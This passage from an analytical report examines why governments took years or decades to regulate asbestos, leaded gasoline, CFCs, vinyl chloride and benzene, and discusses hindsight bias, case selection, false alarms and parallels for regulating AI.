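American agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978 but did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and foam until the Montreal Protocol. The evidence, the manufacturers and the predicted harm were the same for all these uses, but people could easily do without the sprays. This is about the clearest comparison in the five cases, and it suggests that a lag is shorter when the exposure is easy to end. Nine other factors might also have shortened lags, but most of them fit one case and not another.

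### How the harm shows itself

A disease with only one likely cause leaves less room to dispute what caused it. The rare liver cancer among vinyl chloride workers left little doubt about its cause, unlike the leukaemia among benzene workers. Mesothelioma was almost as clear a sign of asbestos exposure, but Britain still took 39 years from Wagner's South African cases to ban the last type of asbestos. By then people were arguing about which types were dangerous and at what dose, and a distinctive disease does much less to settle those questions.

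A short delay between exposure and illness should also shorten the lag, because doctors can more easily connect an illness with a job the patient still has. The five cases offer little evidence on this, since in all of them regulators eventually acted on harm that was slow to appear or had not yet happened. The closest evidence comes from the Bayway refinery deaths, which quickly led to local bans on leaded gasoline, though the bans didn't last. Vinyl chloride took about 20 years to cause cancer, yet regulators issued a rule on it within nine months of Goodrich's report.

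Immediate harm can distract people from long-term harm. The European Environment Agency found that doctors' preoccupation with immediate effects strongly influenced the early exposure standards for asbestos and radiation, while long-term effects got less study. It also found that for asbestos, benzene and several other hazards, visible short-term effects appeared before the long-term ones, sometimes by decades. A regulator who sees one kind of harm therefore has some reason to look for others, though CFCs had no visible short-term effects to prompt such a search.

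Monitoring gives people a record to check when someone raises an alarm. The British Antarctic Survey's long ozone record revealed the ozone hole. But NASA's software had set aside the same low readings, so a record is of little use unless someone examines the unusual readings. Monitoring also did not bring about the American aerosol ban, which came seven years before the hole was discovered. Nobody systematically tracked asbestos workers' health between 1898 and the 1920s, although the European Environment Agency judges that the methods of the time were good enough to do so.

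Officials can also wrongly assume there is no problem when no one has looked for one. Britain identified mad cow disease in 1986. Its agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

Researchers tend to keep studying hazards they already know about. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean searched 78 journals for the years 2000 to 2009 and found about 8,900 articles on lead. The thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered most in need of data had 352 links to articles in total, and five of them did not appear at all. The EPA did not publish that list until 2006, but extending the search to 2011 made little difference.

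### Producers, substitutes and other technologies

A regulator can deal with a few firms more easily than with thousands. Vinyl chloride and CFCs fit this pattern, since 21 companies owned all the American PVC plants and DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs. Leaded gasoline is an exception, because Ethyl dominated the American market and the first national health rule still came 48 years after the 1925 conference. A few firms can also keep a secret more easily, as the vinyl chloride companies did with Maltoni's results. Having few producers probably speeds up a rule once a government wants one, but it can delay the evidence that would persuade the government to act.

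The cost of ending an exposure seems to matter more than whether a substitute exists. CFC sprays are the best example of a ready substitute, but asbestos also had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, and Britain didn't ban it until 1999. Vinyl chloride had no easy substitute and didn't need one, because factories could contain the gas. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules also support this explanation. On the same medical evidence, officials required exhaust ventilation in factories, where it was practical, but refused to require it on ships, where they thought it was impractical.

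A substitute can also start a new lag. Refiners replaced some of the lead in petrol with MTBE, an additive that leaked from storage tanks into groundwater and stayed there. The European Environment Agency suggests that people overlooked this more readily because MTBE seemed to solve the lead problem. Some of the first replacements for asbestos were fibres of a similar size, which turned out to carry similar but much lower risks. A study that stops measuring when the original product is banned will miss the lags in responding to its substitutes.

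A rule can come sooner when another technology depends on it. Catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel, which gave the EPA a reason to require it without proving that lead hurt anyone. None of the other four hazards had similar help, and two of them got rules much faster than lead did, so this kind of help isn't necessary. It also seems to have been partly luck, though Congress contributed by setting limits on other pollutants in the Clean Air Act, which was the only reason carmakers wanted converters.

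### Law, money and pressure

A law that allows action before proof should shorten a lag, and the EPA's lead rule survived in court in 1976 because its statute said "will endanger". But judges upheld OSHA's vinyl chloride rule and struck down its benzene rule under the same statute, so the wording mattered less than how they read it. The European Environment Agency calls the Supreme Court's benzene ruling an anti-precautionary straitjacket that demanded "layer upon layer" of information. That is harsh, since Justice Stevens did not ask for certainty, but OSHA took seven more years to produce a rule with the same limit as the one struck down.

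Independent research funding helped shorten the lag for CFCs, where the government was already paying for work on the stratosphere, and the lack of it lengthened the lag for lead. Company money also produced good evidence on vinyl chloride and asbestos, but the companies then tried to keep it from the public. European manufacturers helped pay for Maltoni's experiments on vinyl chloride, and Turner Brothers asked Doll for the study that linked its asbestos to lung cancer.

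Control over publication may therefore matter more than who pays, but it isn't the only problem. Le Menestrel and Rode point out in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that a company can tilt the published evidence without falsifying anything, by funding the studies most likely to favour it.

Unions, journalists and campaigners can force a government to make a decision it would rather delay. Selikoff found the insulation workers he studied through union records after a manufacturer turned him away, and a television documentary got British ministers to act on asbestos in 1982. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA over lead and CFCs, and each case produced a deadline. However, other litigants got courts to overturn the 1978 benzene rule and the 1989 American asbestos ban.

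Rules that governments can tighten without starting again can shorten the wait for an adequate rule, though not the wait for a first one. The Montreal Protocol was too weak when countries signed it, but its members corrected that within about five years. British ministers could also have replaced the 1931 asbestos regulations without a new Act of Parliament, but they left them in place for 38 years. The Protocol's members, by contrast, had to review their controls regularly, so they could not simply neglect them.

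### Ten factors and five cases

Each lag below is the time from an early warning to the first lasting national rule aimed at the hazard. "Late" means the factor appeared only decades after the warning. A question mark means the answer is disputed or could reasonably be the opposite.

| | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded gasoline (US) | CFCs (US) | Vinyl chloride (US) | Benzene (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
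| **Lag** | 34 years, 1898–1932 | 48 years, 1925–1973 | 4 years, 1974–1978 | 4 years, 1970–1974 | 59 years, 1928–1987 |
| Harm points to one cause | Late | No | No | Yes | No |
| Short latency | No | No? | No | No | No |
| Few producers | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ready substitute | Late | Yes? | Yes, for sprays | No | Yes? |
| Another technology needs the change | No | Late | No | No | No |
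| Law allows action before proof | ? | Late? | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Monitoring already in place | No | No | Yes? | No | No |
| Research independent of producers | Late | Late | Yes | No? | Yes? |
| Pressure from unions, press or courts | Late | Late | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Rule easy to tighten | Yes? | Yes? | Yes, in the treaty | No | No |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of ten factors. Ten yes-or-no factors can combine in 1,024 ways, and five cases show at most five of them. Many different sets of weights would fit these lags perfectly, and the cases can't show which set is right. A permissive legal standard comes closest to dividing the two quick cases from the three slow ones, but the yes-or-no answer for that factor is in doubt in all three slow cases.

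An eleventh candidate is the date of the warning. Both quick cases began with warnings in the 1970s, when the United States had just created the EPA and OSHA. The early warnings about lead and leukaemia came in the 1920s, when no American agency had comparable powers. Those lags shrink to 8 years for lead if counted from Patterson's paper, and to 10 for benzene if counted from the Pliofilm study. However, the European Environment Agency found few clear examples of precautionary action even after the 1970s.

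Comparisons within one case, such as between CFCs in sprays and CFCs in refrigerators, are more informative than comparisons between cases because fewer other factors differ. Another option is to study one hazard that many governments faced.

### Asbestos bans across countries

Any government could read the research on asbestos. Most experts accepted by 1964 that it caused mesothelioma, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had judged all three main types carcinogenic by 1986. The dates below come from Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*, written for a group that campaigns for bans. The list is incomplete and often relies on a single source in each country. Many bans had exceptions, such as cement roofing in Denmark.

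| Decade | Countries that banned white asbestos along with the other types |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Denmark (1980), Iceland (1983), Norway (1984), Sweden (1986), Switzerland (1989) |
| 1990s | Italy (1992), Germany (1993), France (1996), Poland (1997), Britain (1999) |
| 2000s | Chile (2001), Australia (2003), South Africa (2008), South Korea (2009) |
| 2010s | Turkey (2010), Japan (2012), Canada (2018), Colombia (2019) |
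| 2020s | Ukraine (2022), Brazil (2023), United States (2024) |

Azerbaijan's ban takes effect in July 2027. Published evidence reached everyone at about the same time, so it cannot explain a spread of more than 40 years. The European Environment Agency describes similar splits over other hazards. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same research on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and its possible link to a human disease. Only the Americans decided to keep affected animals out of food. According to the preface to the agency's 2001 report, which Grandjean quotes, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

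Countries were more likely to ban asbestos if they had recorded deaths from it among their own citizens. *Must countries shoulder the burden of mesothelioma to ban asbestos?* (Chimed-Ochir, Rath and colleagues, 2022) compared 198 countries. The odds of a ban were 14 times higher where a country identified mesothelioma deaths in its records, and they rose by a further 26% for each extra death per million people a year. A country that records this cancer probably also has good hospitals and a capable civil service, which may explain part of the association. Even so, the result weakens the claim that evidence did not affect the timing of bans.

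The countries that used the most asbestos often had the least of this local evidence. *Asbestos: use, bans and disease burden in Europe* (2014) divides 53 countries into those with early bans, late bans and no ban. Between 1971 and 2000, the countries with no ban used 8.0 kilograms per person a year, compared with 1.6 in the early group and 1.2 in the late one. They recorded an average of 19 mesothelioma deaths a year, compared with 6,270 in the early group. They were probably missing most of their cases, because only 6 of the 19 countries with no ban reported any figures. Latency doesn't explain the gap, because these countries had also used more asbestos per person before 1970.

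Mining and manufacturing interests explain some of the late dates:

- **Canada** mined 1.5 million tonnes in 1970, mostly in Quebec. Its last two mines closed in 2011, and the ban followed in 2018.
- **Brazil** had a national policy of supporting asbestos use. Four industrial states with 70% of the market had banned it by 2001, but mining and export remained legal until the Supreme Court upheld its ruling against the policy in 2023.
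- **Thailand's** cabinet approved a ban in 2011 and never put it into law. Kazan-Allen attributes this to pressure from asbestos companies at home and abroad.
- **Ukraine** announced a ban in 2017, lost it in court on a technicality in 2019 and passed a new one in 2022. Kazan-Allen reports industry pressure there too.
- **Russia**, the largest remaining producer along with China, Brazil and Kazakhstan, banned only the amphibole types in 1999. White asbestos is not one of them.

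The economic stakes of asbestos bans were small for most countries but large for a few towns. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect of bans on national economic growth, though asbestos is such a small part of most economies that the paper's method could have missed one. When the Quebec mines closed, employment in one of the two mining regions fell from 156,000 to 147,000 and recovered within two years. People facing losses like these have a strong reason to fight a ban, while the people it would save don't yet know that it would save them.

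Industry strength also makes ban dates harder to interpret. Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2008), in *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use*, found that asbestos use had usually begun to fall before a ban. *Transnational Dynamics Amid Poor Regulations*, a history of Taiwan's policy, credits the ban there partly to appeals from scholars and health workers and partly to the industry's decline. A ban may therefore come when the industry has become too weak to stop it. But bans were more than a formality, because countries that adopted them cut their use about twice as fast as those that didn't.

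In Japan, pressure for an asbestos ban built up outside government. *Experience of Japan in Achieving a Total Ban on Asbestos* (Furuya and Takahashi, 2017) reports that in 1992 legislators rejected a bill to phase out asbestos without debating it. Unions and civil society groups then formed a coalition and organised victims and their families, and in 2002 the government decided to move towards a ban. A scandal in 2005 brought the total ban forward.

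International agreements may also shorten the lag. *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban*, by Lin, Chien and colleagues, followed 99 countries from 1989 to 2018. Countries that had ratified both an international labour convention on asbestos and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste took an average of 8.9 years to adopt a total ban, compared with 16.9 years for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for government effectiveness, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Governments that already planned to ban asbestos may also have been more willing to ratify the agreements.

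### Organised doubt

Companies can lengthen a lag by keeping a scientific question open. Le Menestrel and Rode call this "manufacturing uncertainty". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tactic in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Because some uncertainty always remains, a company can persuade officials to wait for more research without having to show that its product is safe. In the late 1990s it was already clear that the exposure limit for beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, did not protect workers. The manufacturer Brush Wellman organised a conference that promoted the need for more research before anyone set a new limit.

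Private records are the best way to tell this tactic from honest disagreement. Internal papers show that tobacco companies knew about the effects of nicotine while they were creating doubt in public. Le Menestrel and Rode also report that Exxon publicly denied a climate problem it had identified in private. Dow's 1973 memo on vinyl chloride is more ambiguous, because the company wanted data either to refute the European findings or to explain them.

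Some of the doubt was sincere. A president of Manville, an American asbestos company, later said that its managers had been "unwilling or unable to believe" in the long-term consequences. He had an obvious reason to say they were mistaken rather than dishonest, but people with less to gain also underestimated the danger. Asbestos workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at their firm's Christmas party, forgetting the colleagues who had died. In 1984, anyone who doubted the danger from CFCs could cite the National Academy of Sciences, which had just lowered its estimate of ozone loss again.

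Manville later took the opposite approach and, in 1986, labelled its fibreglass as a possible carcinogen against its lawyers' wishes. Nearly five years passed before it became clear that the excess of cancers was too small to justify the label.

Industry disputed the evidence or fought the rules in all five cases, so opposition alone cannot explain why two of the lags were shorter than the others. Opposition seems to delay rules most where officials demand a lot of proof. The lead companies held off national rules for decades while the government waited for evidence of harm. The vinyl chloride companies objected that no one had shown that exposure below 50 ppm caused cancer, but they lost because the court let OSHA act on incomplete research.

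### Which factors does AI share?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a government could regulate most of that work through them, as OSHA did with vinyl chloride. This becomes much harder once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Ethyl's history is another reason for caution, because AI companies, like Ethyl, control much of the evidence about their own products.

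Victims may notice an AI-enabled fraud or cyberattack within days, while a gradual loss of human skills could take years to show. Some of the most serious predicted harms have not happened yet, so their closest parallel is the 1974 warning about CFCs, which came before anyone had observed ozone loss. But other chemists could test Molina and Rowland's reactions in a laboratory, and forecasts about future AI systems are rarely that easy to check.

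Several of the other factors are weak or missing for AI. AI harms can seldom be traced to one cause. For example, a scam message written by a model can look just like one written by a person. Scientists had a long, independent record of Antarctic ozone, but there is no comparable record of conditions before AI came into wide use. There is also no obvious counterpart to the catalytic converter, although business customers who need reliable systems might put similar pressure on developers.

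A general-purpose model has no ready substitute either. But a government may not need one if it can restrict a single dangerous capability, which would be more like banning CFCs in aerosol sprays than banning them altogether. This approach depends on whether developers can remove or lock the capability without degrading the rest of the model.

When governments write a rule, they can choose the standard of proof and when to review it. Regular review probably matters more for AI than it did for asbestos. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1999 as in 1898, but a rule written for today's AI models may apply to very different ones within a year.

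## How does knowing the outcome distort the dates?

Historians chose the start dates for all five hazards after learning that the hazards were real. That knowledge can make early evidence look stronger than it did at the time, which makes the start date earlier and the lag longer. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

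### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect experimentally in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted his paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence giving the result, but each group got a different result, so three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated, from the information in the passage, how likely each result had been.

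| Result of the war | Estimate by students told no result | Estimate by students told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Hearing a result raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for results that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. If the same is true of hazards, start dates will be least reliable for the hazards that surprised people most.

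He also asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. These ratings matter more for governance lag than the probabilities do, because dating a warning means deciding which facts in an old document were important.

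Fischhoff also tested whether people can set the outcome aside if they try. He told 80 other students the results and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the result. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Historians face a very similar task when they judge what a factory inspector should have made of a report in 1898.

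Fischhoff accepted that some of what people learn from an outcome is real knowledge. Anyone who finds out that a mineral killed thousands of people has learned something true about it. The mistake is to credit that knowledge to people who didn't have it.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reported a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect (0.12) when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failure from 2024, but the sentence it quotes from that study is almost identical to one in the Brazilian abstract, so the two may be the same data. Researchers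 using other methods have found hindsight bias in many settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes. The bias is probably real, but its size varies too much for anyone to subtract a standard correction from a lag.

These experiments also measured probabilities, whereas a lag is measured in years. How far a start date moves depends on the time between pieces of evidence in the record. Suppose a researcher judges that Deane's remark of 1898 just meets the evidence threshold. A slightly more sceptical researcher would reject it and might choose Murray's evidence of 1906 or the Glasgow case of 1928 instead, which would move the start date by 8 or 30 years.

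### Searching backwards

A researcher who knows that asbestos kills will naturally start from the ban, search back through older documents for the word "asbestos", and stop at the oldest remark that fits. Fischhoff compared this reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. He recalled in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced his work. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the American naval commander for failing to notice signals buried in noise before the attack.

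How strong a warning the factory inspectors gave about asbestos depends on how often the other dusts they called injurious turned out to be deadly. Suppose they called a hypothetical 40 dusts injurious. If 10 of those turned out to be deadly, a dust they called injurious had a one-in-four chance of being deadly. If 38 did, the chance was 95%, even though the inspectors' wording about asbestos would be the same.

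Nobody seems to have made that count for the British reports. Bartrip quotes a short list from a 1902 essay by Adelaide Anderson, the Chief Lady Inspector. She gave lead and mercury mining, pottery, and the preparation and weaving of asbestos and flax as examples of the most injurious processes then known. All of them proved dangerous, which suggests that the inspectors' judgement was good, but Anderson was picking out notorious trades for an essay on history. A fair count would have to include every dust that inspectors complained about in passing.

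### The dispute over asbestos

Bartrip thinks that hindsight has misled most historians of asbestos in Britain. He points out that the inspectors' 1899 report had fewer than six lines on asbestos in 536 pages. Specialists took little notice either. Thomas Oliver's *Diseases of Occupation* (1908) had more than 100 pages on dusty trades and did not mention asbestos, and in 1929 a chest specialist could find nothing about it in the standard works on lung disease. The industry was also small, with 3,762 workers in the 1921 census. Bartrip adds that none of the interested parties complained of delay at the time. He concludes that the government acted quickly once it had good evidence in the late 1920s.

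Geoffrey Tweedale and Morris Greenberg read the same years as a series of warnings that officials failed to act on. In *Protecting the Workers*, Tweedale and Hansen trace medical knowledge of the danger back almost a hundred years, to Murray's patient of 1899. They call the patient the first diagnosed fatal case of asbestosis, but note that doctors then knew the disease as fibroid phthisis. Murray had one patient with scarred lungs and a suspicion about the cause, but the modern name makes it sound as if he had identified a new disease.

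Greenberg (2008) goes further in *Selikoff, asbestos and "la trahison des clercs"*, arguing that by 1912 reports from England, France and Italy "left no doubt" about the danger. His best evidence is from 1910, when the Registrar General, who kept the national death records, told the factory inspectors that five workers had died of phthisis within five years at an asbestos textile factory with fewer than 40 staff. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, promptly visited the factory and recommended exhaust ventilation and yearly medical examinations.

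If few workers came and went, the death rate was more than 25 a year for every 1,000 workers. That counts against Bartrip's claim, in his rejoinder to Greenberg and another critic, that Britain had little evidence of a sick workforce before the mid-1920s. But "phthisis" usually meant tuberculosis, which was common, and five deaths at one small factory could have been a chance cluster. Collis himself left asbestos out of his 1915 lectures on dust diseases. Greenberg calls the omission a mystery, and it would be hard to explain if the evidence had left no doubt. Greenberg also concedes that silicosis, lead poisoning and other hazards did far more harm at the time.

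Both sides use the same sentence as evidence. Thomas Legge, the former chief medical inspector, wrote in a book published after his death that "looking back in the light of present knowledge" he felt that opportunities had been badly missed. Gee and Greenberg open their asbestos chapter with it. Bartrip replies that anyone looking back on a career would say the same. Legge's opening words support Bartrip, but Legge also regretted never having examined the workers at the factory where Murray's patient had been employed. He did not need later knowledge to examine them, because he was on the secretariat of the inquiry that heard Murray's evidence in 1906.

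Much of the dispute arises because Greenberg asks what the evidence supported, while Bartrip mostly asks what well-informed people believed. Greenberg's question is better for measuring a governance lag, because the lag includes time lost to institutional ignorance. Greenberg and Bartrip also apply different evidence thresholds. The deaths that Collis investigated come close to meeting the threshold of reasonable grounds for concern, while Bartrip's date fits the stricter threshold of balance of evidence.

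Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bartrip disclosed that Turner & Newall, the asbestos company that owned Turner Brothers, supported his historical work and gave him unrestricted access to its archive. Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, according to the European Environment Agency, and he co-wrote the agency's asbestos chapter. A researcher who copies the 1898 date from the agency is therefore adopting one side's answer, perhaps without knowing about the dispute.

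### The climate warning of 1897

The agency's second volume has a clearer example of hindsight. In *Climate change*, Grassl and Metz's summary dates the first credible warning about the dangers of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897, but the main text describes an 1896 paper by the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius. He argued that burning more coal could warm the Earth's surface, and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the temperature by 3–5°C. His estimate is close to the range of 2–4.5°C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave in 2007.

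But Arrhenius was not alarmed by this, as Grassl and Metz themselves report. He had been worried about cooling, which would have been bad for Scandinavia. An early warning is a report that something may be hazardous, and he did not regard the effect he described as a hazard. Only a reader who already knows that warming is harmful would take his paper for a warning. Deane's report on asbestos qualifies because she called the effects of the dust "evil" and "injurious". Molina and Rowland's work on CFCs also qualifies, since they called for a ban on CFC propellants within months of publishing it.

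The next possible start date is 1938, when the British engineer Guy Callendar connected rising carbon dioxide with the warming that weather stations had measured since 1900. Meteorologists did not believe his carbon dioxide figures. In the passage that Grassl and Metz quote, he too predicted only a gradual rise in the temperature of the colder regions and did not describe it as a danger. The lag to the United Nations climate convention of 1992 is 95 years from the agency's date and 54 years from Callendar's paper. It would be shorter still if measured from the first time a scientist predicted serious harm.

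### Can researchers correct for hindsight?

The European Environment Agency anticipated this problem and, in its 2001 report, asked for conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" and not on "the luxury of hindsight". That was the right aim, but when Fischhoff gave his students almost the same instruction, the average error fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could be due to chance.

The agency's choice of authors may have made this harder, because several had taken part in the events they were dating. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. A scientist's memory of how obvious a danger seemed in 1975 is therefore weak evidence compared with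 a letter the scientist wrote that year. Participants can safely date their own publications, but it is riskier to rely on them to decide whether someone else's earlier warning was already credible.

Using only documents from the period would remove such memories, along with some judgements that look contemporary but were made later. For example, Merewether's view that there had been reasonable grounds for suspicion by about 1911 comes from a 1933 article, three years after his own study had shown how common asbestosis was.

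But the researcher still chooses which old documents to read, and the outcome affects which ones are available. Greenberg reports that American courts opened vast confidential archives of the asbestos industry. Nobody sues over a dust that turns out to be harmless, so its manufacturers' files are more likely to stay closed or be thrown away. A researcher can partly correct for this by reading every factory report from a set period and recording every dust mentioned, though this takes far longer than searching for "asbestos".

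A written evidence threshold stops researchers from lowering the standard when they find a tempting early remark, but someone still has to decide whether a document meets it. Hindsight can affect that decision much more if the threshold is "reasonable grounds for concern" than if it is "a study reporting what share of a defined group of workers had the disease". The second threshold would date the start of the British asbestos lag to Merewether and Price's report of 1930. However, it excludes the five deaths of 1910, and would exclude them even if there had been fifty. Researchers who already know the history can also choose a threshold that produces the lag they want, so they should set it before looking at the cases.

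Giving a range of start dates shows the disagreement that a single date would hide. For the British dust rules, the lag would be 2 to 34 years, which is too wide a range to show whether the government was quick or slow. The range also doesn't account for any error that all the historians share. Bartrip, Tweedale and Greenberg all knew what asbestos did when they chose their dates, so even the latest date could be too early.

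The most direct remedy is *blind coding*, in which the people who rate the evidence don't know the outcome. A researcher would remove the names and dates from old documents, mix in similar ones about other substances, and ask the coders how worrying each one is. The four dusty trades in the 1898 report would make a good small trial. If coders couldn't identify asbestos as worse than the other three, it would be hard to argue that the inspectors should have identified it.

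Fischhoff's method worked because he deliberately chose events his students wouldn't recognise. A researcher can't disguise famous hazards this way. Calling asbestos "mineral A" achieves little if the next line describes workers carding and spinning a fireproof fibre. Anyone who knows a little history will recognise a petrol additive that stops engines knocking, or a refrigerator gas that might destroy ozone. The researcher could cut those details, but they are part of the evidence. The sharp, glass-like particles that the medical inspector saw under the microscope were one of the best reasons to worry about asbestos in 1898, and they are also a strong clue to what it is.

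The researcher could ask coders afterwards to name the substance, then compare those who recognised it with those who didn't. If the hazard is famous, almost all of them may recognise it, leaving too few others for a comparison. Blind coding is therefore most useful for obscure substances, but historians have written least about those. For a well-known hazard, the only dependable way to get ratings free of hindsight is to collect them before anyone knows the outcome.

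## How does the choice of cases distort the picture?

Even when every date is correct, measured lags can mislead if someone chose the cases because of how they ended. Asbestos, leaded gasoline, CFCs, vinyl chloride and benzene all have chapters in *Late lessons from early warnings*. In the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency wrote that its case studies were "all about 'false negatives'", meaning things that governments and others had thought harmless until evidence of harm emerged. A false negative, or missed hazard, is a real hazard that goes unregulated despite warnings.

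The agency picked well-known hazards whose effects people understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. These cases are useful for finding mistakes worth learning from, but they are a poor guide to how long governments usually take to respond or how often the people who raise alarms are right. Researchers call this problem *selection on the outcome*.

The editors knew they lacked cases in which precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, so they asked industry representatives for some. By the editors' account, no suitable ones emerged. Some people also recommended *Facts versus Fears*, an American publication with about 25 supposed examples. The editors offered to use the strongest half-dozen, but after a closer look, those people did not take up the offer.

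### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists issue 100 warnings. Governments regulate 30 real hazards after 5 years and another 30 after 40 years. The remaining 40 warnings are false alarms.

| Cases a researcher studies | Average lag for real hazards | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 slow cases | 40 years | 0% |
| All 60 real hazards | 22.5 years | 0% |
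| All 100 warnings | 22.5 years | 40% |

Historians write about disasters, so the 30 slow cases become famous. A hazard that governments deal with in 5 years leaves fewer victims and less to write about, and hardly anyone remembers a false alarm.

The famous cases include none of the 40 false alarms in the full set of 100 warnings, so someone who reads only those cases will conclude that governments take 40 years to act and that warnings are always right. Acting on every warning immediately then looks like an obvious improvement. In the full set, that policy would avoid 1,350 years of delay across the 60 real hazards, but it would be wrong in the other 40 cases. It might still be worthwhile if delay kills people and needless rules do little harm, but the famous cases alone can't settle that question.

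Studying only slow cases can also make a factor look like the cause of delay when it is just as common in quick cases. Suppose manufacturers fought the evidence in 27 of the 30 slow cases and 27 of the 30 quick ones. Their opposition wouldn't explain why some lags were eight times longer than others, but someone who studied only the slow cases couldn't discover that.

*More or less precaution?*, David Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, lists seven barriers that Gee thinks explain much of the decades-long delay across the case studies, starting with opposition from powerful corporations. He may well be right about corporations, but most of the evidence comes from slow cases, which makes his explanation hard to test. Manufacturers also fought the vinyl chloride rule, which came quickly.

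The two volumes do contain some quicker responses. Gee counts five of the 34 case studies as precautionary action, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed and France's 1984 ban on TBT, a chemical in ship paint. He names three more hazards that regulators dealt with promptly once four to seven people had developed a very rare cancer or, with the pesticide DBCP, lost fertility. The hormones and TBT cases were both in the 2001 volume, so it did not cover only failures to act, but it included no warnings that turned out to be wrong.

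### The search for false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for cases in which governments had regulated something harmless. Later Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set out the method and results for the agency's second volume. They call such a case a *regulatory false positive* and require two things:

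1. Authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took regulatory measures against it.
2. Later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk they suspected.

High confidence means at least 67%, on a scale the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as regulatory measures, but a decision to study a risk further does not.

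The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, most of which came from a handful of publications, including *Facts versus Fears*.

They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against national reviews and journal articles when no such review existed. When expert panels disagreed, they usually declined to call the case a false positive.

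| Verdict | Cases out of 88 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unresolved | About a third | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted on the alarm | About 25 in these three groups together | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
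| Removing one risk would have created another | | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four accepted cases, saccharin and food irradiation, look much like the rules on asbestos or benzene. In 1977 the United States required labels on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed it caused cancer in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reluctant to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. In the other two cases, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to return, and the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976.

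The swine flu case also shows why a needless measure is not always a bad decision. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976, and one died. The new strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received it, and some people died as a result of the programme, but no epidemic followed.

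The 1968 flu pandemic had cost about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented all of a similar loss, the programme would have been worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 1 in 29. This calculation ignores the deaths and assumes that the vaccine works perfectly. But officials in March 1976 could reasonably have put the chance well above that, and it would be hindsight bias to call their decision a blunder because the epidemic didn't arrive.

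One member of the advisory committee also suggested a cheaper precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. A few members reportedly dismissed it during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

### Cox's criticism

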